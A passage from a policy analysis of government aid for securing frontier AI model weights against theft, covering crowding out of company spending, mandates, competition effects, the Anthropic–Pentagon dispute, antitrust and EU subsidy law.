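In theory, public money is less likely to replace company spending when it funds research. Gordon and colleagues note that the payoff from security research is very uncertain and that competitors can often use the results without paying for them. Companies therefore do little of it alone, which leaves less spending for public money to replace. This is reasoning rather than a measured effect, and it applies best to work whose results the whole industry can use. A grant for software that one developer was already writing could still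 replace that developer's own spending.

### Help that a company cannot buy

Companies cannot buy secret intelligence or a fully realistic test attack, although the worked example treats all security as something they can buy. Ladish points out that foreign states can plant spies among a company's staff or corrupt its suppliers' software, which commercial testers cannot legally do. If government hackers provide a test that no commercial firm can, that test does not replace any company spending.

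Even very capable companies have wanted government help with security. After malware corrupted its systems, Google turned to the NSA and agreed to share details of the malicious code in return. An essay published by the Hoover Institution calls the agreement notable because nobody doubted Google's technical expertise. The agreement suggests that a rich company with excellent engineers thought the NSA had something it lacked, though it doesn't establish that the NSA made Google safer.

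In-kind help can improve security even when the company responds by spending less. Suppose the government gives the developer in the worked example intelligence on which defences matter, and every dollar the developer spends becomes twice as effective. The developer cuts its budget from $216 million to $174 million, but the probability of theft still falls from 6.3 to 4.5 percent. For the developer, this is the same as having the government pay half of its security costs. An auditor who looked only at the security budget would see crowding out and miss the improvement.

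This also helps explain the executives' low opinion of technical assistance. Gordon and colleagues asked what would make firms spend more, and assistance that helps each dollar buy more security doesn't necessarily increase spending. The researchers' theoretical work gives more support to sharing information. Executives who are unsure about a threat often put off spending until after a breach, and better information could persuade them to spend sooner.

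In-kind help can still replace company spending when it duplicates what the company already does. A developer might cancel a commercial security test if the government offers a free one, and its staff may watch the network less carefully if they believe the NSA is watching it. The government should therefore concentrate on intelligence and tests that the developer cannot get elsewhere, and leave routine scans to commercial firms.

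### Paying or requiring

A government with authority over the developer can require security instead of paying for it. In the worked example, a law could require the full $900 million of security. The developer would spend $684 million more than before, and its expected losses would fall by $216 million. The government would pay only for inspections and enforcement. It would not need to know what the developer had planned to spend, because inspectors would check whether the defences meet the standard.

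A law that covers every domestic developer also reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful about security. Mitch and colleagues argue that firms are more willing to invest in security if they trust that competitors must meet the same requirements. They compare three ways of enforcing standards with purely voluntary cooperation. Their ratings of these approaches are their own judgements, based on interviews and case studies of other industries.

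| Approach | Who has to comply | Main penalty | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Rising fines, suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to federal agencies | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
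| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | None | Low | Low | Low |

Government-enforced standards would need an act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. Developers would register their models and submit security plans, and the institute would inspect them and run its own attack tests. Only this approach would cover developers that don't sell to the government and don't want to join an industry scheme.

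Mandates also fail, for different reasons. The federal office that enforces privacy rules for American health records lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. The cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than a decade without an update. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used to check compliance missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. AI developers change their systems far faster than chemical plants do, so a detailed rule could be out of date within months.

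A bad rule can even reduce security. Gordon and colleagues show that if a firm has a fixed security budget and already spends it well, requiring it to move money elsewhere makes it less secure. A developer that must buy a particular encryption product may dismiss the people who watch for intruders to fund it. Testing whether attackers can get in avoids some of this problem, because the developer can choose how to keep them out.

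If Congress required SL5 today, no developer could comply, because the necessary technology does not exist. Public research makes a later requirement possible, which is the best argument for funding it even where the government has full power to regulate. A mandate would also make aid easier to target, since the legal minimum would give the government a baseline it could check.

### Whether the leading developers need the money

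In October 2026 Anthropic published its finances in a filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Of this, $72.4 billion was a non-cash accounting charge on securities that investors can convert into shares. *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) gives the company's cash as $112.4 billion.

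The operating loss, which excludes such charges, is a better measure of how the business is doing. It was $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to the investment research company Sacra. Revenue in the first half alone was almost 13 times that loss.

The $900 million in the worked example would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's cash. The example is invented, but Anthropic could pay even if real security costs were many times higher. However, not all of its cash is free to spend. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes a booming business with a "$441 billion asterisk", meaning the company's commitments, which are almost four times its cash. Full-scale SL5 data centres, at tens of billions of dollars, would be a serious expense even for Anthropic, and so would Ladish's third of the budget.

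Anthropic can therefore afford better locks, more guards and a larger security team without public money. So can Google and Meta, which have large advertising businesses. But a company's wealth does not determine how much security it wants. The developer in the worked example would stop at $216 million whether it had $1 billion in the bank or $100 billion, because further spending would return less than it costs. Wealth does allow a developer to meet a legal requirement without help, so the government has little reason to pay a rich one for ordinary measures.

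A developer that is short of cash is a better candidate for a grant. If a smaller company with the same risks wants to spend $216 million but can raise only $50 million, a $100 million grant would increase its security spending by the full $100 million, provided that the company did not move its own money elsewhere. Cash is most likely to replace private spending at the leading companies, which are usually favored for support because they hold the most dangerous models. Those companies have more use for intelligence and realistic tests than for cash.

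### Companies that a mandate cannot reach or might burden

A British mandate would not apply to weights that an American company keeps in Texas. Britain could make good security a condition of selling AI in Britain, but the company might leave the British market, and the condition would have little effect on a model that the company uses only internally. Offering help may therefore be the best remaining option. Paying for a foreign developer's security is still hypothetical, and it would be even harder to check from abroad what the company would have spent without the money. If American law already required the measures, British money would replace spending the company had to make anyway. If American law did not require them, a British offer might make the US government slower to do so.

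Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security requirements might slow American developers and so help companies in countries such as China that face no similar rules. But weak security would help those companies too if they obtained a stolen model.

Within a country, the burden of security requirements may fall hardest on small companies. An isolated network and a round-the-clock security team cost a lot even if a developer has few customers, and Google can spread that cost over far more revenue than a start-up can. Rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow would keep new competitors out. Mitch and colleagues would limit this by basing requirements on the risk each model poses, so a small company with a harmless model would face little or no burden.

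The difficult case is a small company whose model is as dangerous as a large company's. The company's size doesn't make the model less attractive to thieves, so a lower security standard would be a mistake. The government could apply the full standard and pay part of the cost. It could also check the company's accounts to see whether the company could have afforded the work alone, which is easier than finding out what a rich developer had planned to spend.

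## How aid to one developer affects its competitors

Security aid can affect which developers succeed as well as how safe their weights are. Paying part of a small company's security bill may help it compete with Google, while giving the same help to Google would make it harder for the small company to compete. The aid would have these effects even if the government cared only about preventing theft.

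### How protection becomes an advantage

The most obvious advantage of aid is that it saves the developer money. In the worked example, a $200 million gift frees the same amount of the developer's planned security spending, letting it rent computing or cut prices. In-kind help also saves money. In the same example, free intelligence leaves the developer about $135 million better off than an identical competitor without it, counting both its smaller security budget and its lower expected loss from theft.

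Aid may also let a developer train or release a model sooner. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security once models pass certain thresholds. A developer that strictly followed such a rule would have to wait until its defences were strong enough, and government help would shorten the wait. This matters little while the recommendation is voluntary, but it matters more when officials influence when developers can proceed. The administration asked developers to pause work on breaking encryption partly because China might steal the results. A developer whose defences had withstood an NSA attack test would have a better case for resuming that work.

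Companies need security clearances to do classified government work. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A government that sped up this process for one developer would give it a head start in selling to the military without paying it anything.

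Customers cannot inspect how well a developer guards its weights, so they may treat government help as an endorsement. The available evidence instead concerns government disapproval. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, many worried about being associated with it. Official approval probably affects customers less than an official ban does, but the developer's salespeople could still cite it.

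Early warning of an attack gives the developer that receives it time to fix the weakness. The attackers may then turn to a competitor that received no warning, which leaves that competitor in more danger than before. Giving help in kind, such as warnings, instead of cash therefore removes only part of the competitive problem.

Aid also brings burdens, such as slower research and government specialists near the machines. In the worked example, the developer would need at least $468 million in aid to be as well off as before after raising its security spending to $900 million. Any aid above that amount benefits it commercially, though officials could only estimate the figure.

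### Choosing whom to help

If a government gives security aid to the developers whose model weights are most dangerous, most of it will go to the largest companies, because the most capable models cost the most to train. The aid then helps those companies stay ahead, and their next models qualify for more aid.

Dividing aid equally avoids favoring one developer over another, but it wastes money. Suppose a government divides $1 billion equally among 50 developers, and only five of them have weights that a foreign intelligence service would want. Each developer gets $20 million, and $900 million goes to guarding models that few people would steal. If the government instead divides the money among the five, each gets $200 million. But in the worked example, a gift of that size adds no security at a developer that already plans to spend $216 million. The five would gain an advantage over the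 other 45 without their weights becoming any safer. Choosing recipients by danger therefore works best for help that rich companies cannot buy.

The government must also decide whether to name the recipients. A public list would show thieves which weights officials consider most worth stealing, while a secret one would prevent competitors from checking for favouritism. Publishing the list is probably better, because there are so few frontier developers that secrecy would hide little from a foreign intelligence service. The details of the help each company receives could stay secret.

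### Developers that publish their weights

A developer that publishes its weights has little to protect afterwards, so aid for guarding weights favours developers that keep theirs closed. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models, so no government could usefully guard them now. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models that other people have built from Qwen. Aid that makes closed weights cheaper to protect also makes publishing less attractive by comparison. Supporters of published weights argue that they strengthen competition and make it easier for customers to change suppliers, so the public could lose some of these benefits if aid led a developer to stop publishing.

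Developers that plan to publish their weights may still need security aid, because every model starts out unpublished. A thief could copy the weights before the developer has finished testing the model. The tests may also show that the model is too dangerous to publish, and a developer that had never invested in security would then struggle to keep it private. A government could help such developers until they publish the weights.

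Many companies publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss models but not those of its flagship models. Meta published its Llama weights through 2025 but did not publish those of Muse Spark, which it introduced in 2026. A government could therefore decide eligibility for security aid model by model instead of classing whole companies as open or closed.

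Closed developers might also argue that aid only offsets security costs that developers who publish their weights avoid. This is less convincing, because closed developers withhold their weights partly to make money from them. A government could instead offer publishers a different kind of help, such as ways for customers to check that nobody has tampered with a downloaded model.

Governments have their own reason not to discourage companies from publishing model weights. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding published weights can run the model without depending on the company that made it. He overstates how closely published models match the best closed ones, but even a somewhat weaker model would give a government this independence.

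### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that decides who gets security help could use it to reward friendly companies and punish critics. The 2026 conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an example of government pressure on a developer, although it concerned military contracts rather than security aid.

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help it use AI in national security work, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and it had received Top Secret clearance with those limits in place. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

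On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide services without the limits. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. NNSA, the agency that had offered hospitals free protection, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

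Hegseth applied the label under two laws, and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the courts disagreed about his motives.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the label | A 2010 provision on sabotage by adversaries | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
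| Result | Struck down the label, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Upheld the label by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The appeals court held that the 2018 law does not require the company to have a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks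 a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's competitors gained while the lawsuits continued. On 31 August the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Gemini on its internal AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By mid-September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Some of this is ordinary purchasing, since even the judge who ruled for Anthropic said the Pentagon could choose its own supplier.

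Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists government actions as a risk. Anthropic was rich enough to absorb the loss, but a smaller developer might have had to give in.

The conflict matters for security aid because the NSA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency both belong to the Pentagon. Much of the help that developers cannot buy, including secret intelligence, realistic attack tests and staff vetting, would come from agencies that answer to Hegseth. A developer that relied on these agencies might worry about losing their help if it refused a contract.

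Courts offer only partial protection. The US Constitution generally bars officials from withholding even an optional benefit to punish speech, but the company has to prove the motive. The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, had evidence of motive in social media posts in which Trump and Hegseth denounced Anthropic. An agency that quietly stopped passing on warnings would leave much less evidence, and the company might not know what it had missed. The appeals court's reasoning would also help an agency that said it acted because the company had refused a contract term.

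The government kept working with Anthropic during the dispute. On 4 March, five days after the ban, a senior Pentagon official emailed chief executive Dario Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. In April White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it. Officials wanted the model enough to deal with a company they had called a threat, and they would presumably want to protect a model they used. A developer whose model is just as dangerous but has no government users has less reason to expect protection.

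### When another company captures the subsidy

Aid to a small developer can benefit a large one. Xu and colleagues studied a mathematical model of a market in which an established developer sells access to its AI, a business adapts that AI for its own customers, and a competing developer arrives later. The established developer chooses its price and how much technical information to publish. The government then pays part of the business's cost each time it uses the AI.

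Without a subsidy, the established developer may keep its price low so that the business gains experience with its AI and stays when the competitor arrives. A subsidy that covers part of the price increases use, which can make a high price more profitable. For example, if the developer would charge $10 without a subsidy but charges $13 when the government pays $2, the business pays $11 instead of $10. The developer also publishes less, which makes its AI harder to adapt. In this case, the subsidy reduces total welfare even before counting its cost to the government. Under other conditions, a small subsidy helps the business, its customers and both developers.

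This result is theoretical, and its setting is quite different from security aid. The subsidy goes to a customer for using AI, and the analysis doesn't cover the theft or protection of weights. But it shows how a supplier with few competitors can capture a subsidy paid to its customer. If a government paid for small developers to keep their weights in highly secure data centres, the cloud companies that own those centres could raise their prices. One of these companies, Google, competes with the developers. The government could limit the price increases by negotiating the price itself or inviting several cloud companies to bid.

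### Making the aid fairer

Published rules would make favouritism harder. Under the government-enforced standards that Mitch and colleagues describe, developers assess their own models and then receive a risk tier. An aid programme could offer the same package to every developer in the top tier, whatever its size or relations with the Pentagon. A developer left out could argue that it met the criteria. The largest companies would still get most of the help, but because of their models rather than their connections. Officials would need to check the assessments, since a developer that wanted aid might exaggerate the danger of its models.

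Sharing the results of public research would also reduce the advantage. If the government pays for a secure chip design or an audit of common software, it can license the result to every eligible developer on the same day and the same terms. It can also send threat warnings to all of them at once. Large companies would still install new tools faster because they have more engineers, so smaller ones might need help.

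Open standards let any developer see what good security requires, but competitors may try to write them in their own favour. In the 1980s American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they were not immune from antitrust law. Large AI developers could similarly write their own systems into a security standard. This is harder to do if the standard specifies which attacks a system must withstand instead of naming particular products.

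Separating aid from procurement would address the problem that the Anthropic conflict exposed. A civilian agency could decide who qualifies for aid, under a rule that refusing a government contract does not affect eligibility. The separation would be incomplete because the NSA would still supply much of the intelligence, but the civilian agency could pass that intelligence to every qualifying developer. RAND's scheme for authorising AI for federal use would instead tie security to procurement, by making government sales the main reward for good security.

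### When competitors work together on security

Developers could protect weights better by cooperating, but American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. The legal risk depends on what they agree to do. Warning each other about a phishing campaign is fairly safe. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law added an antitrust exemption for such sharing, but the exemption expires unless Congress renews it. Companies can also research secure hardware together, and a 1984 law limits the damages they face if they notify the government of the project.

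Other forms of cooperation are riskier. Developers that discuss security budgets may reveal their costs and plans. A shared list of suspect employees could become a hiring blacklist. If developers jointly refuse to buy from an insecure supplier, the supplier may call it a boycott.

An agreement to delay powerful models until everyone reaches SL4 would be especially risky under antitrust law. It would address Anthropic's complaint that a developer acting alone falls behind, but it would also be an agreement among competitors to hold back their products. A court might strike it down even if it were meant to improve safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

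The government can reduce this risk by supervising the cooperation. The Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement can use it as a defence against antitrust claims. But a security group run by the leading developers could shut out newcomers, so the government should make admission depend on the same published risk test as the aid. A law requiring SL4 would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each developer would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

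## Which subsidy rules apply

Subsidy law limits what a government may give AI developers, and how strict the limits are depends mainly on which government pays. A member state of the European Union usually needs permission from the European Commission, the EU's executive, before it gives a large sum to one company. Britain lets its public bodies assess their own subsidies and exempts those given for national security. The United States has no general control on subsidies, although an American grant can still create legal problems for its recipient in Europe. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on public money for guarding model weights, so how these rules apply to it is unsettled.

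### A member state pays for a secure data centre

Suppose France gives a French AI developer €100 million towards a secure data centre that the developer will own. The grant is State aid if it meets every condition in Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the notion of State aid* (2016) explains each condition, although the EU courts ultimately decide what the conditions mean.

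The subsidy rules apply only if the money comes from the state and the state is responsible for the decision to give it. A grant from a ministry meets both conditions. Paying through a state-owned bank would do little to help France avoid the rules, because the Commission can infer the government's involvement from circumstances, such as whether the bank could have decided without considering what officials wanted. It does not have to prove that a minister ordered the payment. A grant that the EU awards directly to a company falls outside the rules because no member state controls the money.

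The rules apply only if the recipient is an "undertaking", which means any body that offers goods or services on a market. A developer that sells access to its models is one, even if it is a nonprofit. The test applies to each activity separately, so the rules can cover a university's consulting business but not its training of a model for independent research. A company might argue that the rules also don't cover a model it never sells, such as Anthropic's "Model 2", but this looks weak because such a model helps to build the products the company does sell.

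To count as state aid, the grant must also give the developer an advantage. Lexxion's *Commission Notice on the Notion of State Aid* describes this as any state intervention that reduces the costs a business should normally bear, and a company normally pays for its own buildings and locks. Showing that the grant buys additional security would not remove the advantage, because even a developer that would never have built the data centre with its own money ends up with a building that somebody else paid for. France could not avoid the problem by first requiring SL4 by law and then covering the bill, because EU practice treats the cost of obeying the law as an ordinary business cost.

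France could instead keep the building and charge rent. According to a European Commission press release, users of publicly funded infrastructure receive no aid if they pay a market price, for instance one set by an open tender. The government-owned data centres that Nevo proposes for the United States could work this way in Europe. But nobody rents out SL5 data centres, so there is no market price to copy. France would probably have to base the rent on the building's costs plus a normal return, and any discount would be aid.

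A subsidy counts as state aid only if it is selective, meaning that it favours some businesses over others. A grant to one named company is selective. The Commission would probably say the same of a scheme open to every developer whose model passes a published danger test, if only one or two French companies could ever pass. Published criteria make aid fairer to competitors, but they don't exempt it from the rules.

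Finally, the aid must threaten to distort competition and must affect trade between member states. *Distortion of Competition and Effect on Trade* (Derenne and Eymard, 2023) notes that these conditions are formally separate, but that officials and judges often treat them together in practice. Neither is hard to meet, because the treaty requires only a threat of distortion and AI companies sell to customers across Europe over the internet. The Commission accepts that some purely local services have no effect on trade, but this does not help a frontier developer.

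The French grant therefore appears to meet every criterion for State aid. France would have to notify the Commission and wait for its approval before paying. The Commission has two months from a complete notification to make its first decision, and an in-depth investigation can take far longer. If France paid before approval, a competitor could sue in a French court. If the Commission then found the aid incompatible with the single market, it could order France to recover the money with interest. Most of the financial risk falls on the developer, which may already have spent the grant on construction. The EFTA Surveillance Authority applies matching rules in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

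### When security counts as a public task

France's best argument that the grant isn't aid is that protecting the country from foreign spies is the state's own job. Article 107(1) does not apply where the state exercises public power. The Commission's examples include the army, the police, and air and maritime traffic control.

A private company can sometimes carry out such a task. In 1997 the Court of Justice ruled on a company that monitored pollution in the oil port of Genoa on behalf of the port authority. The company charged the port's users for the work, but the court held that the monitoring was a public task and not an economic activity because of its nature, its aim and the rules that governed it.

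Airports are a closer comparison because they combine public security and private business on one site. According to EUbusiness, the EU courts confirmed in cases about the Paris and Leipzig-Halle airports that some airport activities are not economic. In the Leipzig-Halle case, the Commission had put the aid for a new runway at €350 million. The General Court annulled that figure in 2011 because part of the money paid for public tasks such as policing. The rest of the funding remained subject to the State aid rules.

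The Commission's 2014 guidelines on airports limit the exception in two ways. Public money may cover only the cost of the public task, and a state that normally makes airports pay a particular cost cannot pay it for one favoured airport. Lexxion's *The New Guidelines on State Aid to Airports and Airlines (part 1)* separates the costs of what an airport needs to function from costs that exist because the government wants something done there. Immigration checks are in the second group because an airport has no commercial interest in who enters the country.

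An AI developer has a very strong commercial interest in controlling who copies its weights. By that reasoning, ordinary locks, guards and network security are a normal cost of running an AI company, and a state that pays for them relieves the company of it. Watching for foreign spies around the site is much more likely to count as a public task, because only a state can do counterintelligence work.

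The hard case is protection against other states, meaning SL4 and SL5. In France's favour, the army is on the Commission's list, and defending a country from foreign powers is a core state function. Similarly, the United States does not require reactor owners to design their reactors to withstand attack by an enemy state. However, the model weights are a company's property, and the company would suffer a large part of the loss from an attack. France could reply that it would pay only for protection beyond what the developer wants for itself, which in the worked example is the spending between $216 million and $900 million. But protecting other people does not in itself make a company's spending a public task. Governments often make companies pay for such protection, as they do when carmakers have to fit brakes that protect pedestrians.

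The exception probably covers the officials, intelligence and police powers that a state brings to a site, but probably not the building or the isolated network. France would have a better case if its own staff operated the protective equipment and the state kept ownership of it. This argument is untested, and a developer that relied on it without notifying the Commission would risk losing the whole grant.

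Free attack testing falls somewhere in between. It is close to national defence when an intelligence agency imitates a hostile service's secret methods, but when the agency runs the kind of scan that commercial firms sell, it mainly saves the developer money. This matches the economic distinction between help that a company can buy and help that it cannot.

### Small grants, research and approval from Brussels

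Most State aid does not need individual approval. As of December 2026, a member state can give a company and the rest of its group a combined total of up to €300,000 over three years without notifying the European Commission. That is roughly what NNSA spent on upgrades at an average American hospital. Services count toward the limit at their value, so even free testing can exceed it. If six government testers spent eight months on a developer's network and each cost €10,000 a month, the aid would be worth €480,000.

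For larger sums, the General Block Exemption Regulation approves whole categories of aid in advance. The European Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation* says that 69 percent of active aid measures in 2024 relied on it. Research is the most useful category for security. Under the regulation, a company can receive up to €55 million per project for fundamental research, €35 million for industrial research and €25 million for experimental development, the stage closest to a finished product. The state may normally pay all eligible costs for fundamental research, half for industrial research and a quarter for experimental development, with higher shares for small companies and some joint projects.

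A prototype of a tamper-resistant chip might qualify. If it counted as industrial research and cost €40 million, a government could normally pay €20 million of that without asking the Commission. The €100 million data centre would exceed all of these ceilings, and it isn't mainly research. The regulation has no obvious category for guards and walls at a large company.

The regulation also has its own version of the test for additional security. The company must apply before work on the project starts, so a developer that asks for money for an isolated network it has already begun to build would fail. For a one-off grant to a large company, the government must also check that the aid makes the project bigger or faster, or leads the company to spend more on it.

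All these research figures may soon change. The regulation expires at the end of December 2026, and the Commission plans to have its replacement in force on 1 January 2027, so projects that begin in 2027 will need the new figures. The new text was still a draft when The Guild's *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026) appeared on 28 October. According to Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, the draft would let governments treat industrial research and experimental development as a single category and allow more generous rates for small amounts.

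The €100 million grant would need individual approval. Under Article 107(3)(c), the Commission can allow aid that develops an economic activity without harming trade too much, and it has done so for strategic technology. In November 2026 it approved two German grants worth €57.6 million, one for a factory making laser machines that cut silicon wafers and the other for a plant making chemicals for chip production. The Brussels Times' *EU greenlights €57.6m German aid to boost chip manufacturing race* (2026) reports that these were the 20th and 21st approvals under the Commission's principles for chips, and that the earlier ones came to about €15.2 billion. The Commission has no such principles for aid to guard AI weights, so the first government to apply would have to make its case without them.

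The Commission would check whether the grant was necessary and no larger than it had to be. It often measures this by the funding gap, the amount by which a project's costs exceed its benefits to the company. In the worked example, the gap is $468 million, the smallest grant that would persuade the developer to raise its security spending to $900 million. A real developer would have to estimate its own losses from theft, and it would have an incentive to underestimate them because a lower estimate would widen the gap.

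Several governments could also apply together. Article 107(3)(b) allows aid for an important project of common European interest, which normally involves at least four member states and must benefit others besides the companies and countries that take part. In 2023 the Commission approved up to €1.2 billion for a cloud computing project proposed by seven countries. Secure hardware that any European developer could use would suit this route much better than one developer's private data centre.

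Governments can also compensate a company for providing a public service that the market would not provide properly. New rules that exempt some of this compensation from notification took effect in January 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission adopts new SGEI decision declaring compatibility of public service compensation*. A developer guarding its own weights mostly serves itself, so it would be hard to argue that it is providing a public service. The argument would be more plausible for an independent operator that offered secure space to every developer on the same terms, though it is untested in both cases.

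### The security exception in Article 346

Article 346 of the same treaty lets a member state protect its essential security interests, which could include preventing foreign spies from stealing AI. But its main exception covers only measures connected with making or trading in arms, munitions and war material, and it refers to a list of military products that the member states drew up in 1958. The measures must also not harm competition in products that have no specifically military purpose.

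A model that writes code for banks and answers schoolchildren's questions is not war material in any ordinary sense. The Court of Justice has been strict even about equipment that armed forces buy. In 2012 it considered a turntable that the Finnish military had bought for electronic warfare work. The court held that if such equipment also has largely similar civilian uses, the exception applies only when the equipment's own characteristics, and not just the buyer's intended use, show that it was specially designed for military purposes.

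A version of a model built for targeting or military intelligence would have a better chance of qualifying for the exception, and so might a separate data centre that holds only that version. Most frontier models are general products with both military and civilian users. If France used the exception to pay for protecting a general model, it would also benefit the developer's commercial business, and the treaty forbids that effect on competition.

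Article 346 also lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. France might use this to keep a list of the developer's weaknesses out of its application to the Commission. But withholding details does not make the aid lawful, and the Commission would still need enough information to assess it. If the Commission thinks a state is misusing Article 346, it can go directly to the Court of Justice, which hears such cases in private.

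### When the United States pays

If the United States paid the French developer €100 million, the grant would not be State aid, because the money would not come from an EU member state. It might instead fall under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2560* (2022), known as the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission act against subsidies from outside the EU that distort competition within it.

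The regulation covers a financial contribution from a non-EU state that benefits a company doing business in the EU and is limited to certain companies or industries. US government funding for Anthropic's or OpenAI's security could count, because both companies sell in the EU. A contribution can be a service, so free attack testing could also qualify. Compensation for burdens that a government has imposed counts too, so the US government could not avoid the regulation by ordering a developer to reach SL5 and then refunding the cost.

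The Foreign Subsidies Regulation allows foreign subsidies unless they distort the EU market, whereas State aid is illegal until the Commission or an exemption allows it. The regulation treats a subsidy of up to €4 million over three years as unlikely to distort the market, and one of up to €200,000 per donor country over three years as not distorting it. The €200,000 limit comes from an older rule on small amounts of aid. A newer rule sets the limit for member states at €300,000, but the regulation still refers to the older one.

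For subsidies above €4 million, the Commission looks at the subsidy's size, purpose and conditions, and at how much business the company does in Europe. Paying a company's running costs is more likely to distort the market than paying for an investment. Funding an isolated network may therefore be less risky for a donor than paying guards' salaries every year. Guidelines from January 2026 also distinguish money aimed at a company's EU operations from money with no clear destination, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Final Guidelines*. Security for a data centre in Texas is still connected to Europe, because it protects the same model that European customers use and frees money that the developer can spend anywhere.

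According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Foreign Subsidies Regulation*, the Commission only has to show that the subsidy contributes to a potential negative effect.

A company does not have to report a security grant simply because it received one. The duty to notify arises in two situations:

- **A merger or takeover.** One of the merging companies, the target or the joint venture is established in the EU and has sales there of at least €500 million, and the companies involved have received more than €50 million from non-EU states in the previous three years.
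- **A large public contract.** The contract is worth at least €250 million, and the bidder and its main suppliers have received at least €4 million from one non-EU state in the previous three years. If the buyer divides the contract into lots, the lots the company bids for must also be worth at least €125 million together.

These amounts count all financial contributions, including a government's ordinary purchases, so a developer with large Pentagon contracts could pass €50 million without receiving any subsidy. After notifying the Commission of a merger, the developer must wait 25 working days, and another 90 or more if the Commission opens an in-depth investigation. If it goes ahead without notifying, it risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide sales.

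The Commission can also investigate on its own initiative, and it would most likely deal with a security grant this way. It has rarely used this power. By July 2026, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) listed two such in-depth investigations, into the security scanner maker Nuctech and the wind turbine maker Goldwind. The Nuctech case took 20 months to get from an inspection order to an in-depth investigation. In-depth investigations are also rare for public contracts. On the trade blog Djaghe, Jean Heilman Grier counts 5,150 company submissions up to May 2026 and only four in-depth investigations, all into Chinese firms. American aid for guarding weights does not look like an early target, although nothing in the regulation exempts it.

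If the Commission finds a distortion, it can apply a balancing test, weighing the harm against the subsidy's benefits to the development of the activity in the EU and to wider goals such as research. A developer could argue that Europeans are safer if nobody steals its model. *Commission publishes Foreign Subsidies Regulation Guidelines* explains that the Commission also considers whether the same benefit is possible without the distortion. That would count against a cash grant if free intelligence would have protected the weights equally well. Companies told the Commission's 2026 review that there were no examples yet of the test in practice, so nobody knows how much weight the Commission would give to security.

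Some of the remedies could weaken the security that this kind of aid pays for. The Commission can order a company to repay a subsidy with interest, sell assets, reduce its market presence, license what the subsidy helped it develop, publish research results, or give competitors access to subsidised facilities. Letting competitors into a secure data centre would admit outsiders it was built to exclude, and publishing research on its defences could help attackers. The remedies must be proportionate, and where several would work, the Commission should choose the least burdensome. Repayment would usually be the safest remedy for the weights.

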